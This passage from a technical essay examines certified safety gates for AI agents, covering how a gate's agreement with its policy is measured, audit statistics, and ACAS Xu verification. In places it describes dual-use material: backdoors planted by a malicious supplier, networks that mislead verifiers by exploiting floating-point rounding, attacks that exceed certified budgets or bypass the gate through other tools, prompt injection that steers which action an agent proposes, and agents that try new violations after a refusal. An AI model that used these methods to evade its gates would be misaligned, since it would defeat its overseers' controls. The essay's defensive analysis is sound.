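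Cullen and colleagues also object that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more security than anyone has proved. The results on fraud support both complaints. Two gates had certificates for the same budget, but one approved 41 per cent of the fraud and the other 4.4 per cent. A buyer who compared only the certificates could not have chosen between them.

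No one appears to have published a reply. The best statement of the opposing case is an earlier paper, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which defends proofs about changes of limited size. It argues that certification ends the cycle in which each new defence is broken by a new attack, and that resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. It also disputes the common belief that developers must always give up accuracy to get certified robustness.

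The first argument holds for attacks within the budget, such as the one that failed against Delattre and colleagues' certified gate. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack succeeded by exceeding the budget. The claim about a minimal requirement is compatible with Cullen and colleagues' position, because a model can meet a minimal requirement and still be insecure.

Even that claim is too strong for gates. An uncertified gate that approved sanctions scores only up to 0.40 would satisfy the payment policy throughout every neighbourhood, because its approvals would stay far enough inside the policy's limit. A gate needs this margin, and a robustness certificate helps to establish it only if the developer also has a bound on the gate's error.

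## How agreement between a gate and its policy is measured

To bound a gate's error, a developer has to compare its decisions with the policy's. Different ways of scoring the comparison can rank the same gates in opposite orders.

### Three gates and 100 payments

Of the 100 invented payments from earlier, the policy allows 50 throughout the neighbourhood, allows 30 on the observed record but not throughout the neighbourhood, and forbids 20 on the observed record. The table compares the learned gate, which approved 40 of the payments, with two gates that run the written rule.

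| Measure | Rule on the observed record | Learned gate with certificates | Rule over the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments approved | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Point accuracy | 100% | 58% | 70% |
| False allows, judged on the observed record | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| False allows, judged over the neighbourhood | 37.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Robust-safe coverage | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Jaccard index | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

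Point accuracy is the share of records on which the gate and the policy give the same answer. It is a sensible measure if the records are exact. If they may be slightly wrong, a gate that makes 30 unsafe approvals still gets the highest score, while the gate in the last column scores lower because of 30 refusals that any sound gate must make.

The false-allow rate depends on whether one evaluates the policy only on the observed record or over the whole neighbourhood, as in the certified false-allow rate.

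The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the approved payments and the truly safe ones. It divides the number of payments in both sets by the number in at least one of them, which for the learned gate is 37/(40 + 50 − 37). The index doesn't show whether a gate's errors are approvals of unsafe payments or rejections of safe ones. A gate that approved only 25 of the 50 safe payments would score 0.5, and so would a gate that approved all 100 payments.

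### Errors near the limit

A policy usually gives the same answer over wide ranges of inputs, and any competent gate matches it on those inputs. Mistakes are concentrated near the points where the policy's answer changes, and a test set may have few cases there.

For example, the policy of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is a large table that gives an advisory for each position of another aircraft. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues trained networks to imitate this table. When the other aircraft is more than 10,000 feet away, 95 per cent of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a network that always gave that advisory would be 95 per cent accurate at that range. When it is less than 5,000 feet away, only 15 per cent are "clear of conflict", and most of the rest are strong left or right turns. The networks agreed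 with the table on about 95 per cent of inputs overall, but less often at short range, where a mistake is most dangerous.

A certificate can be wrong even where the gate and the policy make the same decision. The payment gate with a sanctions limit of 0.58 instead of 0.52 certifies approvals only below 0.48, so its wrong certificates are at scores between 0.42 and 0.48. The gate and the policy both allow the payment on all of those records, so a reviewer who checked each certified approval against the observed record would find no mistakes. To find the wrong certificates, the reviewer has to check what the policy requires at the worst record in the neighbourhood.

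### A benchmark with known answers

Delattre and colleagues could measure agreement in their benchmark because Open Policy Agent supplied the policy's answer for any record. They ran the benchmark with three random seeds, using 800 cases in each of three domains, and deliberately placed many of the cases near a limit.

| Gate | Point accuracy | False allows | Robust-safe coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
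| Exact rule on the observed record | 1.00 | 0.30 | not given |
| Uncertified network | about 0.91 | 0.23 | not given |
| Certified Lipschitz gate | about 0.91 | 0 (upper bound 0.022) | about 65% |
| Certified smoothed gate | not given | 0 | about 1.6% |
| CAGE-Exact | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Accuracy did not indicate safety in either of two comparisons. The uncertified network was less accurate than the exact rule but had a lower false-allow rate, presumably because some of its mistakes were refusals near the limit. The network was as accurate as the Lipschitz gate, but the Lipschitz gate's measured false-allow rate was zero.

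The accuracy of 1.00 for CAGE-Exact must refer to the rule before the neighbourhood check. The complete gate refuses some actions that the policy allows on the observed record, so its decisions can't match the policy's on every record.

The smoothed gate drew only 800 noisy copies per label combination and refused nearly everything. The Lipschitz gate made no false allows, so its Jaccard index and its coverage were equal, both 0.65. In the comparison with complete verification, its coverage was only 32 to 37 per cent. Delattre and colleagues do not explain the difference, though they may have scaled the input fields differently.

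False-allow rates also depend on the choice of cases. A rule that read only the observed record had a rate of 0.30 in this benchmark, 0.50 in a synthetic finance test and 0.75 on a set of real card records balanced across categories. The share of borderline cases differed between the samples, so the higher rates don't mean that the rule was worse. Rates for two gates are comparable only if both were tested on the same cases.

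### What zero errors can show

The Lipschitz gate's zero comes with an upper bound because a gate with a small error rate will often pass a short test. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate such a bound, contains every true rate p that is compatible with the observed rate p̂ in the sense that

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

Here n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If there were no errors, p̂ = 0. Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ z²(1 − p)/n, and therefore

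p ≤ z²/(n + z²).

Delattre and colleagues calculated this bound for 91 of their reported zeros. Four of them show the range.

| What they counted | Cases with no error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Certified approvals under an EU payment threshold | 8 | 32.4% |
| Certified approvals in the standard synthetic test | 24 | 13.8% |
| Complete agent runs | 300 | 1.26% |
| Forbidden finance records | 17,200 | 0.02% |

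The first result is compatible with a gate that gets nearly a third of its approvals wrong, even though all four results appear as 0 in a summary table. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation for eight cases gives 36.9 per cent. A developer would need about 380 error-free approvals to lower the bound to 1 per cent, and about 3,840 to lower it to 0.1 per cent. This evidence builds up slowly when a gate approves little. The benchmark's bound of 0.022 corresponds to about 170 approvals.

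Even a very low bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier for neural networks, notes that engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and argues that this could not prove a continuous network free of faults. If none of those encounters had revealed a fault, the bound would be about 2.6 in a million. That is a good result for typical encounters, but the network could still turn the aircraft the wrong way every time it approaches at a particular angle.

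### Audits after deployment

Traffic and policies change, so a developer needs to keep measuring agreement. Usually, people label a sample of the approved actions. The labels arrive late, sometimes because the facts aren't known sooner, as when a cardholder takes weeks to report a fraud. They also cover only approvals. Nobody finds out whether a refused payment would have turned out well, so this kind of audit can't measure coverage.

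Delattre and colleagues simulated audits on the card records, with labels that arrived after an hour, a day or a week. Their detector compares the false-allow rate in two windows of 500 to 5,000 decisions and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold of 2 or 5 percentage points. They ran each of the 18 resulting settings three times.

When the researchers introduced a strong shift in the labels, the detector caught it in every run at 15 of the 18 settings, with no false alarms at those settings. It reduced exposure to the fault by at least 90 per cent, although the alarm came only after roughly the full labelling delay. When they made the gate slightly too permissive, the detector caught the change only at the 2-point threshold, in one or two runs out of three. That is worrying because an audit of fidelity should find exactly this kind of change.

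Lowering the threshold further would not help much. If the normal false-allow rate is 30 per cent and each window holds 500 audited approvals, the difference between windows typically varies by about 3 points by chance alone, which is more than the 2-point threshold. With no fault present, small windows and a low threshold together gave a false-alarm rate of about 17 per cent. Larger windows reduce the noise but take longer to fill.

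A developer may also want a running upper bound on the false-allow rate. An ordinary 95 per cent bound is valid only if it is calculated once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the developer recalculates it every day and stops when the result looks good, the chance that the true rate exceeds the bound is much higher than 5 per cent. An anytime-valid bound allows repeated checks by dividing the 5 per cent chance of error among them.

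Suppose a developer computes an upper bound on the error rate after every 50 labels and allows the k-th bound a 0.05/(k(k + 1)) chance of being wrong. These chances add up to 5 per cent even if the checks never stop, so every bound holds with 95 per cent confidence overall. After 500 labels with no errors, the tenth check gives an upper bound of about 1.5 per cent. A single planned check of the same data would give 0.6 per cent.

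Such a bound responds slowly to a change in the error rate because it covers the gate's whole history. After 10,000 audits at an error rate of 2 per cent, another 1,000 at 12 per cent raise the average only to 2.9 per cent. In a partly synthetic test by Delattre and colleagues, the error rate jumped from 2 to 12 per cent, and their rule halted the gate 9,881 audits later. About 1,200 of the approvals audited in between would have been wrong. The researchers therefore recommend using the window detector as well.

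### Two rates for the same stream

The figures from these audits are hard to reconcile. Delattre and colleagues report an audited rate of certified false allows of 0.28 to 0.34 on the card stream before they introduced any fault. They also report that 500 to 1,000 audits on the same stream were enough to establish an anytime-valid upper bound of 0.021.

The two figures can't describe the same quantity. At a rate of 0.28, 1,000 audits would find about 280 errors, but even an ordinary 95 per cent bound can be as low as 0.021 only if the audits find 13 or fewer. The researchers attribute the higher figure to the weak signal in the fraud labels, which is consistent with the gate's AUC of only about 0.72. The paper is unclear about the lower figure, which might be a share of all audited decisions instead of approvals, or might come from a sample with less fraud.

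The paper's discussion of limitations mentions only the figure of 0.021. Until someone establishes what that figure measures, it can't support the conclusion that audits have shown the learned gates to be faithful to within about 2 per cent, though a reader could take it that way.

### Proving that two models agree

If the policy exists as code, a developer can try to prove agreement instead of estimating it. A policy made of inequalities w · x ≤ b forbids an action when any of them fails. For each inequality and each combination of labels, a complete verifier can search for the highest value of h among the records that violate the inequality. If h is never positive for any of these records, the gate approves nothing that the policy forbids. This establishes the missing premise for every record the gate could receive, not just those in one neighbourhood.

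If h is positive somewhere, the search still gives a useful result, because the highest value is the allowance η that corrects the gate.

The same kind of search can look for an input on which two networks' decisions differ. A developer could use it before replacing a large gate with a smaller one. If it finds no difference, the new gate is as faithful to the policy as the old one and makes any mistakes the old one made.

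Anyone who has the policy as code can usually run it, so a proof about a learned substitute is worthwhile mainly when the policy is too large or too slow to run. For example, the ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

### Falling back on the table

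To compare their network with the table, Damour and colleagues divided the input space into boxes whose corners are table entries. For each box, a verifier computed which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. The box passed if the table also gave each of those advisories for that box, so the network did not have to match the table everywhere. A fast, approximate verifier checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower, exact verifiers took two to three days on the boxes it left undecided.

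For every box that failed the check, the aircraft stores the original table entries. In flight, a small program finds which box the aircraft is in and uses that box's stored entries if there are any, and the network otherwise. Each answer therefore comes either from the table or from a network that has passed the check for that box. A less accurate network means more entries to store, but it doesn't make the system less faithful. The networks took up between 122 and 218 megabytes, and the stored entries took up well under one megabyte.

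The proof covers only one speed for each aircraft and one value of the time until they reach the same altitude. The researchers set these limits to make the work manageable, reducing the number of boxes from nearly 37 billion to 304,000. In 87 per cent of those boxes, the table gives a single advisory, which the network must match. In the others, the network may give any advisory found at a corner of the box, so it might switch from a left turn to a right turn at a different point than the table-based system would.

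Christensen and colleagues used a simpler check on two open-source systems modelled on early prototypes of ACAS X. They ran the networks on every point in the tables, about 2.2 million for one system and 36.5 million for the other, and stored every wrong answer. The best designs got at least 97 per cent right. They deliberately trained and tested on the same points because the network only had to reproduce a known table, though this would normally be a serious mistake.

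Their combined system is correct at every point in the table, but an aircraft is rarely at one of those points. In the horizontal system, for example, neighbouring bearings in the table are 9 degrees apart on average. Christensen and colleagues note that their check covers only the points, while the boxes used by Damour and colleagues cover continuous regions.

A payment gate could close this gap by rounding its inputs. With two source labels and scores rounded to two decimal places, there are only 202 possible records, and testing all of them would prove agreement on the observed record. The gate could then check the records in a neighbourhood one by one. This works only for very short records, because ten fields with 101 values each give more than 10²⁰ combinations.

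These methods all require a reference that gives the policy's correct decision for any case. Pagetti (2022) describes ACAS Xu, where the reference is a table, as the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)". A policy against fraud has no such table.

### When the supplier is dishonest

Testing finds mistakes that occur in ordinary cases or that a tester thinks to look for. A malicious supplier could hide a mistake that occurs only in unusual cases a tester wouldn't think to try. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how someone who trains a classifier can give it a secret trigger that no practical amount of testing will reveal.

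Their method uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives whatever answer the supplier chose. The key holder can hide the signature in small changes to the input. A tester without the key could find such an input only by forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A gate of this kind could pass millions of tests and still approve any payment the supplier wanted.

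This result assumes a malicious supplier, a secure signature scheme, and a tester who can query the classifier but not inspect it. For testers who can also read the weights and training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability only for certain algorithms that learn over random features. In that case, the supplier can use the prescribed algorithm and data and only has to tamper with the randomness. These results do not imply that honest training produces hidden triggers.

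The input must also be long enough to hide a signature. Signatures are typically hundreds of bits long, so one could not fit in a payment record with 202 possible values, which carries fewer than eight bits. One could easily fit in the long emails that a filter reads.

A proven bound on the gate's slope would also help. If h can't change by more than the distance a record moves, a hidden change of 0.01 can't turn a refusal at h = −0.20 into an approval. The buyer would have to verify the bound from the weights instead of trusting the supplier's figure. The supplier could still give the gate a wrong limit, but labelled cases could expose an error that wide.

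### When people are the only reference

If the policy exists only as human judgements, the simplest reference is a set of labelled cases that the developer has not used for training. These must also be separate from any cases used to calibrate a threshold, because the gate will look better on those cases than on new ones.

Sometimes the label records what happened, as with fraud. In the fraud test, Delattre and colleagues found a stricter setting at which the certified gate approved none of the 68 frauds in any of three runs. For a single run, that gives an upper bound of 5.3 per cent on the share of fraud approved. But these labels exist only for transactions that took place, so when the researchers let an attacker alter a fraudulent record within the budget, they had to assume that the altered transaction would still be fraud.

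People can judge cases that never happened. A developer could take a certified approval, generate other records from its neighbourhood, and ask reviewers whether they would allow the action on each. One refusal proves that the certified approval was wrong. If the reviewers allow the action every time, that is weaker evidence that the approval was right, because they can check only some of the infinitely many records in the neighbourhood.

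Reviewers could settle the question with far fewer cases if they agreed on a general principle, such as that a higher risk score never makes a payment more acceptable. For the record "credit check, 0.46", they would need to judge only two payments, one with a credit-check score of 0.56 and one with a sanctions score of 0.56. If they allowed both, then by the principle they would also allow every other record in the neighbourhood. When there are several numerical fields and the principle holds for each, the reviewers can judge one record per label combination, with every numerical field raised by the full budget. That record is slightly outside the neighbourhood but at least as risky as any record in it with the same labels, so if they allow it, they would allow those too. This would take 8 to 18 judgements per approval, which is too many for routine use but feasible for an audit.

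Reviewers also disagree, which limits what any such test can measure. If two reviewers disagree on 8 per cent of cases, a certified false-allow rate of 2 per cent means little until someone decides whose answer counts. The developer could choose in advance to treat an action as forbidden if any reviewer objects. This makes the rate well defined and errs on the side of safety, but lowers the measured coverage of a gate that would have satisfied most reviewers.

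## Why a certified gate does not certify the system

Even if the reviewers agree on every case and the gate's decisions always match theirs, the agent can still make a payment that the policy forbids. A certificate covers one decision about one record, and it assumes that the true record is in the neighbourhood and that the agent can act only through the gate. In practice, an agent takes many steps, and other software builds its records and carries out its actions.

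### Two sound checks that fail together

A developer might check a payment in two separate ways. One check tests whether the policy would still allow the payment if the source label were wrong, and the other tests whether it would still allow the payment if the score were shifted. Both run the written rule exactly, so the gate can't deviate from the policy. Even so, Delattre and colleagues prove that approving every payment that passes both checks is not safe.

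Let q = 0.60 be the credit-check limit, and let Δ = 0.08 be how far the sanctions limit is below it. The budget ε is 0.10. For a record labeled "credit check" with score x, the checks are as follows.

| What may be wrong | Test | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The score | x + ε ≤ q | 0.50 |
| The label | x ≤ q − Δ | 0.52 |
| Both | x + ε ≤ q − Δ | 0.42 |

Scores above 0.42 and up to 0.50 pass both separate checks, but a wrong label and a shifted score together could take them over the limit. In general, the affected scores are those above q − Δ − ε and up to the smaller of q − ε and q − Δ. This interval's length is the smaller of Δ and ε, here 0.08, so some scores are affected whenever Δ and ε are both positive.

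Separate checks are not enough because the label determines which limit applies to the score. If both sources had the same limit, Δ would be zero and separate checks would be enough. CAGE-Exact can safely test a policy's inequalities one at a time because it tests each over the whole neighbourhood. A developer can therefore check the rules separately, but not the types of error.

The number of affected payments depends on how many scores fall in the interval. On real card transactions with ε at 0.10, Delattre and colleagues found that 1.1 per cent of records were affected when Δ was 0.02 and 4.0 per cent when it was 0.15. Raising Δ to 0.30 made no difference, as the formula predicts. On server data, the share rose from 0.2 to 19.1 per cent as Δ went from 0.02 to 0.15, and then also stopped rising.

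They then let agents act on such records, running each attack 300 times in each domain. A run counted as unsafe if it ended with the agent violating the policy by approving money or suppressing an alert.

| Gate | Unsafe runs, finance | Unsafe runs, server monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% |
| Two separate checks | 100% | 40% |
| Check made before the tool returns its record | 44% | 23% |
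| Joint check | 0% | 0% |

Two sound checks did no better than having no gate, which was certain in advance because the researchers had chosen records that pass both. On a mixture of cases, the separate checks reduced unsafe runs from 24 to 14 per cent in server monitoring but only from 33 to 32 per cent in finance. The checks therefore help somewhat, but an attacker who knows about the gap can target it.

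The French housing rule described earlier shows that the gap also exists in a policy the researchers didn't write. Its income ceilings for different zones are between 5,029 and 34,543 euros apart. The observed-record gate granted 1,773 (8.9 per cent) of the 20,000 applications that Delattre and colleagues generated. Each of these applicants would stay eligible if only the zone were wrong or only the income were slightly off, so a separate check for each error would also have granted all 1,773. Because the applications were generated, 8.9 per cent is not an estimate for real applicants.

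### Records outside the neighbourhood

The joint check is sound only if the true record is in the neighbourhood. For a gate that runs the policy exactly, this gives a simple bound:

P(false allow) ≤ P(the true record is outside the neighbourhood).

The right-hand side depends on the data, so a better proof about the gate can't reduce it. Delattre and colleagues chose their budget of 0.10 by injecting faults, but a score also changes as it ages. When they compared successive readings for the same card, the 95th percentile of the change passed 0.10 after about ten seconds.

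They measured a false-allow rate for the whole system of 1.8 per cent with data 60 seconds old and 7.1 per cent with data 120 days old. A finer-grained test gave 3 to 5 per cent for delays of 30 to 90 seconds, so the 60-second figure may be too low. The certified false-allow rate stayed at zero throughout because it includes only errors inside the declared neighbourhood, so a developer who monitored only that rate would have seen no problem. The researchers recommend recomputing the score at the moment of the decision.

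An exact rule engine can also make the wrong decision when its data is out of date. On a test cluster, a registry still listed lax limits for an environment after strict ones had taken effect. The admission software read the old entry and let an oversized workload start, but refused the same workload once the registry was up to date.

An attacker can also look for changes slightly larger than the budget. With a shift of 0.11, 4.6 per cent of certified approvals in finance and 8.3 per cent in server monitoring became false allows. With a shift of 0.50, nearly all of them did. The payment example shows why the rate starts low. CAGE-Exact approves scores up to 0.42, and a shift of 0.11 can push only those above 0.41 past the sanctions limit, while a larger shift can push more of them past it.

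A second wrong label did more damage than the slightly larger shift. With the score shift still within 0.10, it led to false allows on 12.6 per cent of certified approvals in finance and 29.7 per cent in server monitoring.

Declaring a larger budget would cover more of these errors, but the gate would approve less. In one experiment, adding eight irrelevant labels to the neighbourhood cut robust-safe coverage from 17.2 to 0.2 per cent. Some faults are also too large for any useful budget. For example, if two cache entries share a key, the software may return a record about something else. The 95th percentile of the resulting shift was about 1.2, or twelve times the budget, and false allows reached 32.5 per cent in finance. The remedy is to check the record's identity before it reaches the gate.

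### The software around the gate

The program that builds the record is in the trusted base. Delattre and colleagues corrupted the record by changing a field at random with a given probability, then tested a gate that treated the record as correct. False allows rose from zero to 0.25 per cent when the probability was 5 per cent, and to 1.7 per cent when it was 40 per cent.

The increase is small because most random changes don't affect the decision. An attacker who controlled the builder would change the fields that affect it. In a separate test, a sound gate allowed 28 per cent of fabricated records when the fabrication gap was 0.40 and all of them when it was 0.80.

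The system also depends on the program that carries out the action. If the gate correctly approves a transfer to one account and the account number changes before the money moves, the payment goes to the wrong account. Liu Yanglet and colleagues therefore add a condition called conformance, which requires the executed steps to match the certified ones. If they don't match, the system must halt, undo its work or ask for help before it does anything irreversible. Their proof that every executed sequence is permissible depends on both conformance and a sound certifier.

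Some actions never reach the gate. An agent that can't use the refund tool may still issue the same refund through a general-purpose command or another service. On the test cluster, the deployed policy covered only one of two routes, checking requests to create a workload but not requests to enlarge one. A gate's certificate and test scores stay the same when someone adds a tool that bypasses it. Developers therefore have to find every route to an effect, and look again whenever the agent gets new tools or permissions.

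A gate's decision can also be correct for an action that the agent should never have proposed. Delattre and colleagues' gate doesn't take untrusted text as input, so planted instructions can't change its decision on a given action, but they can change which action the model proposes. In one test, the unsafe execution rate was still 31 per cent under attacks that steered the model towards a different kind of action.

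An attacker who can't cause a false allow can still cause refusals. In a simulation, an attacker who chose requests close to the policy's limits raised the exact gate's refusal rate from 41 to 99 per cent. The gate stayed sound, but almost every decision went to human reviewers. Human review is a weak fallback if reviewers are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands.

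### Permitted steps, forbidden sequences

All of these failures can happen in a single step, but a sequence of steps can break a policy even if every record is exact and every action goes through the gate. Liu Yanglet and colleagues prove this with a policy that allows at most five queries to a protected database within a set time. Each query is permissible on its own, but making six within that time breaks the policy. Similarly, a gate that only limits each payment to 500 euros would approve three payments of 400 euros to the same person in one day, even if the policy also limits the daily total to 1,000.

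The gate can enforce the daily limit if it has a memory. Ray describes a gate that keeps a running total for each recipient and day. When the agent proposes a transfer of v, the gate allows it only if

amount already sent + v ≤ daily limit.

This turns a rule about the whole day into one the gate can check at each step. The running totals and the clock then become part of the trusted base, because a gate that fails to record a payment or uses the wrong date will allow too much.

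Small errors can also accumulate. If each recorded amount may be 5 euros too low, the true total after 20 payments could be 100 euros higher than the recorded one. To guarantee a limit of 1,000 euros after those 20 payments, the gate would have to stop at a recorded total of 900 euros. Delattre and colleagues certify a single decision, and they list errors that accumulate over several turns as uncertified.

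Adding memory makes the policy itself harder to analyse. Ray considers rules with two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can always tell whether a rule of this kind forbids anything. The problem becomes solvable if counters only increase and the rule compares each one only with a fixed number. Under some further restrictions, such rules can express daily caps, quotas and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

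### What the agent does after a refusal

When a gate blocks an action, the agent usually sees the refusal and tries something else. Ray uses two imaginary agents to show that this can make tests of the gate misleading. The agents behave identically without a gate, but if a gate blocks the first step, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. The gate's judge is equally accurate for both agents.

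Preventing every violation takes more intervention with the second agent. Logs recorded without a gate contain no refusals, so we can't tell which kind of agent produced them. Ray proves that if both kinds are possible, no method can determine the best achievable trade-off between safety and blocking from ungated logs and the judge's scores alone. Finding that trade-off requires running the agent with the gate on.

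A good gate should therefore consider what will follow its decision. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is a violation, w the cost of blocking a compliant action, and λ the price the developer puts on a violation. Ray's optimal gate blocks the action when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ,

where Γ is how much worse the rest of the task is likely to go after a block than after an approval. If blocking has no effect on the future, Γ is zero and the gate blocks whenever p is at least w/(λ + w), which is a fixed threshold. If a refusal is likely to provoke something worse, Γ is positive and the gate should be slower to block.

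Ray solved a small two-step model exactly, with the risk of a violation limited to 5 per cent. A fixed threshold had a blocking cost of 1.137. A gate that used the current score and the step number reduced this to 0.863, and one that used the whole history reduced it to 0.551. The agent in the model is artificial, but the results show how much avoidable blocking cost a fixed threshold can add.

In the static tests, a judge with 7 billion parameters was much better than one with 3 billion at recognising when an instruction came from an untrusted source. But when Ray later tested gates on a running agent, the gate with the smaller judge prevented more attacks.

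| Gate | Successful attacks in 949 runs | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge blocked far more calls, which probably explains most of its advantage. The reduction from 45 to 30 attacks with the larger judge was small enough to be due to chance.

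A paired test compared 389 tasks with and without the gate. With the larger judge, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. With the smaller judge, the figures were 34 and 5. Ray concludes that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour and created some of the attacks that succeeded only with the gate. Some of the 22 may be ordinary variation between runs, which repeated runs without a gate would help to measure. Either way, subtracting the attacks a gate is known to block from the ungated total would give the wrong count of attacks that succeed with the gate.

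### Correct advice and colliding aircraft

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is the best-known case of researchers verifying a component before examining the loop around it. Its policy is the large table of advisories described earlier. To save memory, developers of an early prototype trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, each covering a different combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

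The 2017 Reluplex paper proved properties of these networks, for example that they don't advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each property concerns the advice at one moment. But the system is meant to prevent collisions, and whether it does depends on a long series of advisories, each of which changes the aircraft's course and so the situation for the next one.

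Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They worked backwards from positions in which the aircraft had collided, looking for earlier positions from which the networks' advice could have led there. To keep the search finite, they rounded the positions and headings to a grid. If they couldn't prove safety, they made the grid finer until they either proved it or found an encounter in which the unrounded system also caused a collision.

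They found such encounters even though they assumed that the sensors were perfect, one aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the other flew in a straight line. In one encounter they list step by step, the aircraft are about 4,200 feet apart at step 60. The networks advise a weak right turn for nine steps and then a strong one, but by step 71 the aircraft are less than 1,800 feet apart. The system uses at least four different networks during those twelve steps, so a proof about any one of them would cover only part of the manoeuvre.

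The collisions don't contradict the Reluplex proofs. An aircraft can receive a turn advisory at every step, and so never receive "clear of conflict" at the wrong moment, but still turn too late or too gently to avoid a collision.

They also don't show which part of the design is at fault. Finding out would require flying the same encounters with the original table in control. If the aircraft still collided, the table itself would be inadequate, and even a perfect copy of it would cause the same collisions. If they didn't, the networks' small departures from the table would have added up to a serious failure. This matters for Damour and colleagues' design, which uses the table wherever a network fails its check, because that helps with the networks' mistakes but keeps any that the table makes.

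### Proofs about rounded numbers

Even a proof about a single advisory may apply only to an idealised network, because many verifiers ignore the computer's rounding. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives a number slightly above 0.6, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. If a program computed a payment's score as this sum and refused any payment scoring above 0.6, the order of addition would determine whether the payment was approved.

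Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker can exploit such differences. They searched for images that a verifier had declared safe from small changes but that the running network misclassified after such a change. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes a verifier that is right about the ideal network from one that is right about the deployed network. It presents networks that detect details of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and change their behavior accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested.

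In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 0.5 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because numbers of that size are too widely spaced to record the half. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives zero. A computer that does the subtraction first gets 0.5 instead. Someone who designs a network's weights can use this difference as a switch that is on in one computer and off in another.

A developer who trains the network honestly is unlikely to produce such a switch, and ordinary rounding errors are tiny compared with a budget of 0.10. The developer can allow for them by requiring slightly more than the usual margin before approving an action. The layers of the network in CAGE-Lip also never stretch distances, so they don't magnify a rounding error as it passes through. The extra margin must still be based on a proven upper limit on rounding error for the actual hardware and software, and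 a change to either may invalidate that limit.

### Contracts between the parts

Since each part relies on the others, one response is to write down what each part assumes and guarantees. In the payment system, the record builder would guarantee that the true record is in the neighbourhood. The gate's certificate assumes this and guarantees that the policy allows the action. The payment program assumes that the action it receives is approved, and guarantees to carry out only that action.

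*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of this kind for agents in general, in which each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules, such as not disturbing anyone during rest periods. The second checks the plan against the current state of the building, and drops one room because a clinical procedure has closed it. The third controls speed and force while the robot moves, and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

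They argue that no single layer could do all three jobs, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. This argument is convincing for a robot, but a payment agent has no motion to control and would have little use for the third layer. For a payment agent, the general idea of linked contracts seems more useful than the exact number of layers.

The guarantees are probabilities, and one can combine them without assuming that failures are independent. If each of the three layers succeeds with probability 0.99, each fails at most 1 per cent of the time, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 3 per cent. The system is therefore safe with probability of at least

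0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97.

Bensalem and colleagues offer a second bound, meant to account for layers failing together, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails at the same time. As published, it isn't a valid lower bound. If all three layers always fail together, it adds 0.01 three times and gives 1.00, although the true figure is 0.99. This is a serious mistake in practice, because shared failures are likely when several layers use the same language model.

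They also give an exact formula, which multiplies the first layer's success rate by the second's rate in cases where the first succeeded, and then by the third's rate in cases where both did. In the same example, this gives the correct result, 0.99 × 1 × 1 = 0.99. These conditional rates are hard to measure. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so standard formulas for independent samples don't apply, and the uncertainty grows with each added layer. The developer also has to measure the rates again after replacing the model or when conditions change. Bensalem and colleagues list all of these as open problems, along with systems in which several agents send one another instructions.

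The guarantee weakens as tasks get longer. If it were 0.97 for one decision, adding the risks in the same way would reduce it to 0.40 for 20 decisions and to zero for 34. A contract for the record builder based on the 95th percentile of its errors would give no guarantee for 20 decisions, because it allows a 5 per cent chance of escape at each one and these risks add up to 100 per cent.

### Verifying the whole loop

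Adding up risks treats every step as a fresh chance to fail. Control engineers can often do better by proving that a system which starts in a safe state can stay in one indefinitely. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe the main methods. (Their certificate is a function that identifies a set of safe states, whereas a gate's certificate is a proof about its decisions.)

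Take a car that approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop. At a distance of 8 metres it hasn't hit anything, so a check of the current state would pass, but a crash is already unavoidable. A better test uses the function

h = d − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the maximum braking. It is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If the driver brakes fully, d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate a, so h changes at the rate

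−v + (v/a) × a = 0.

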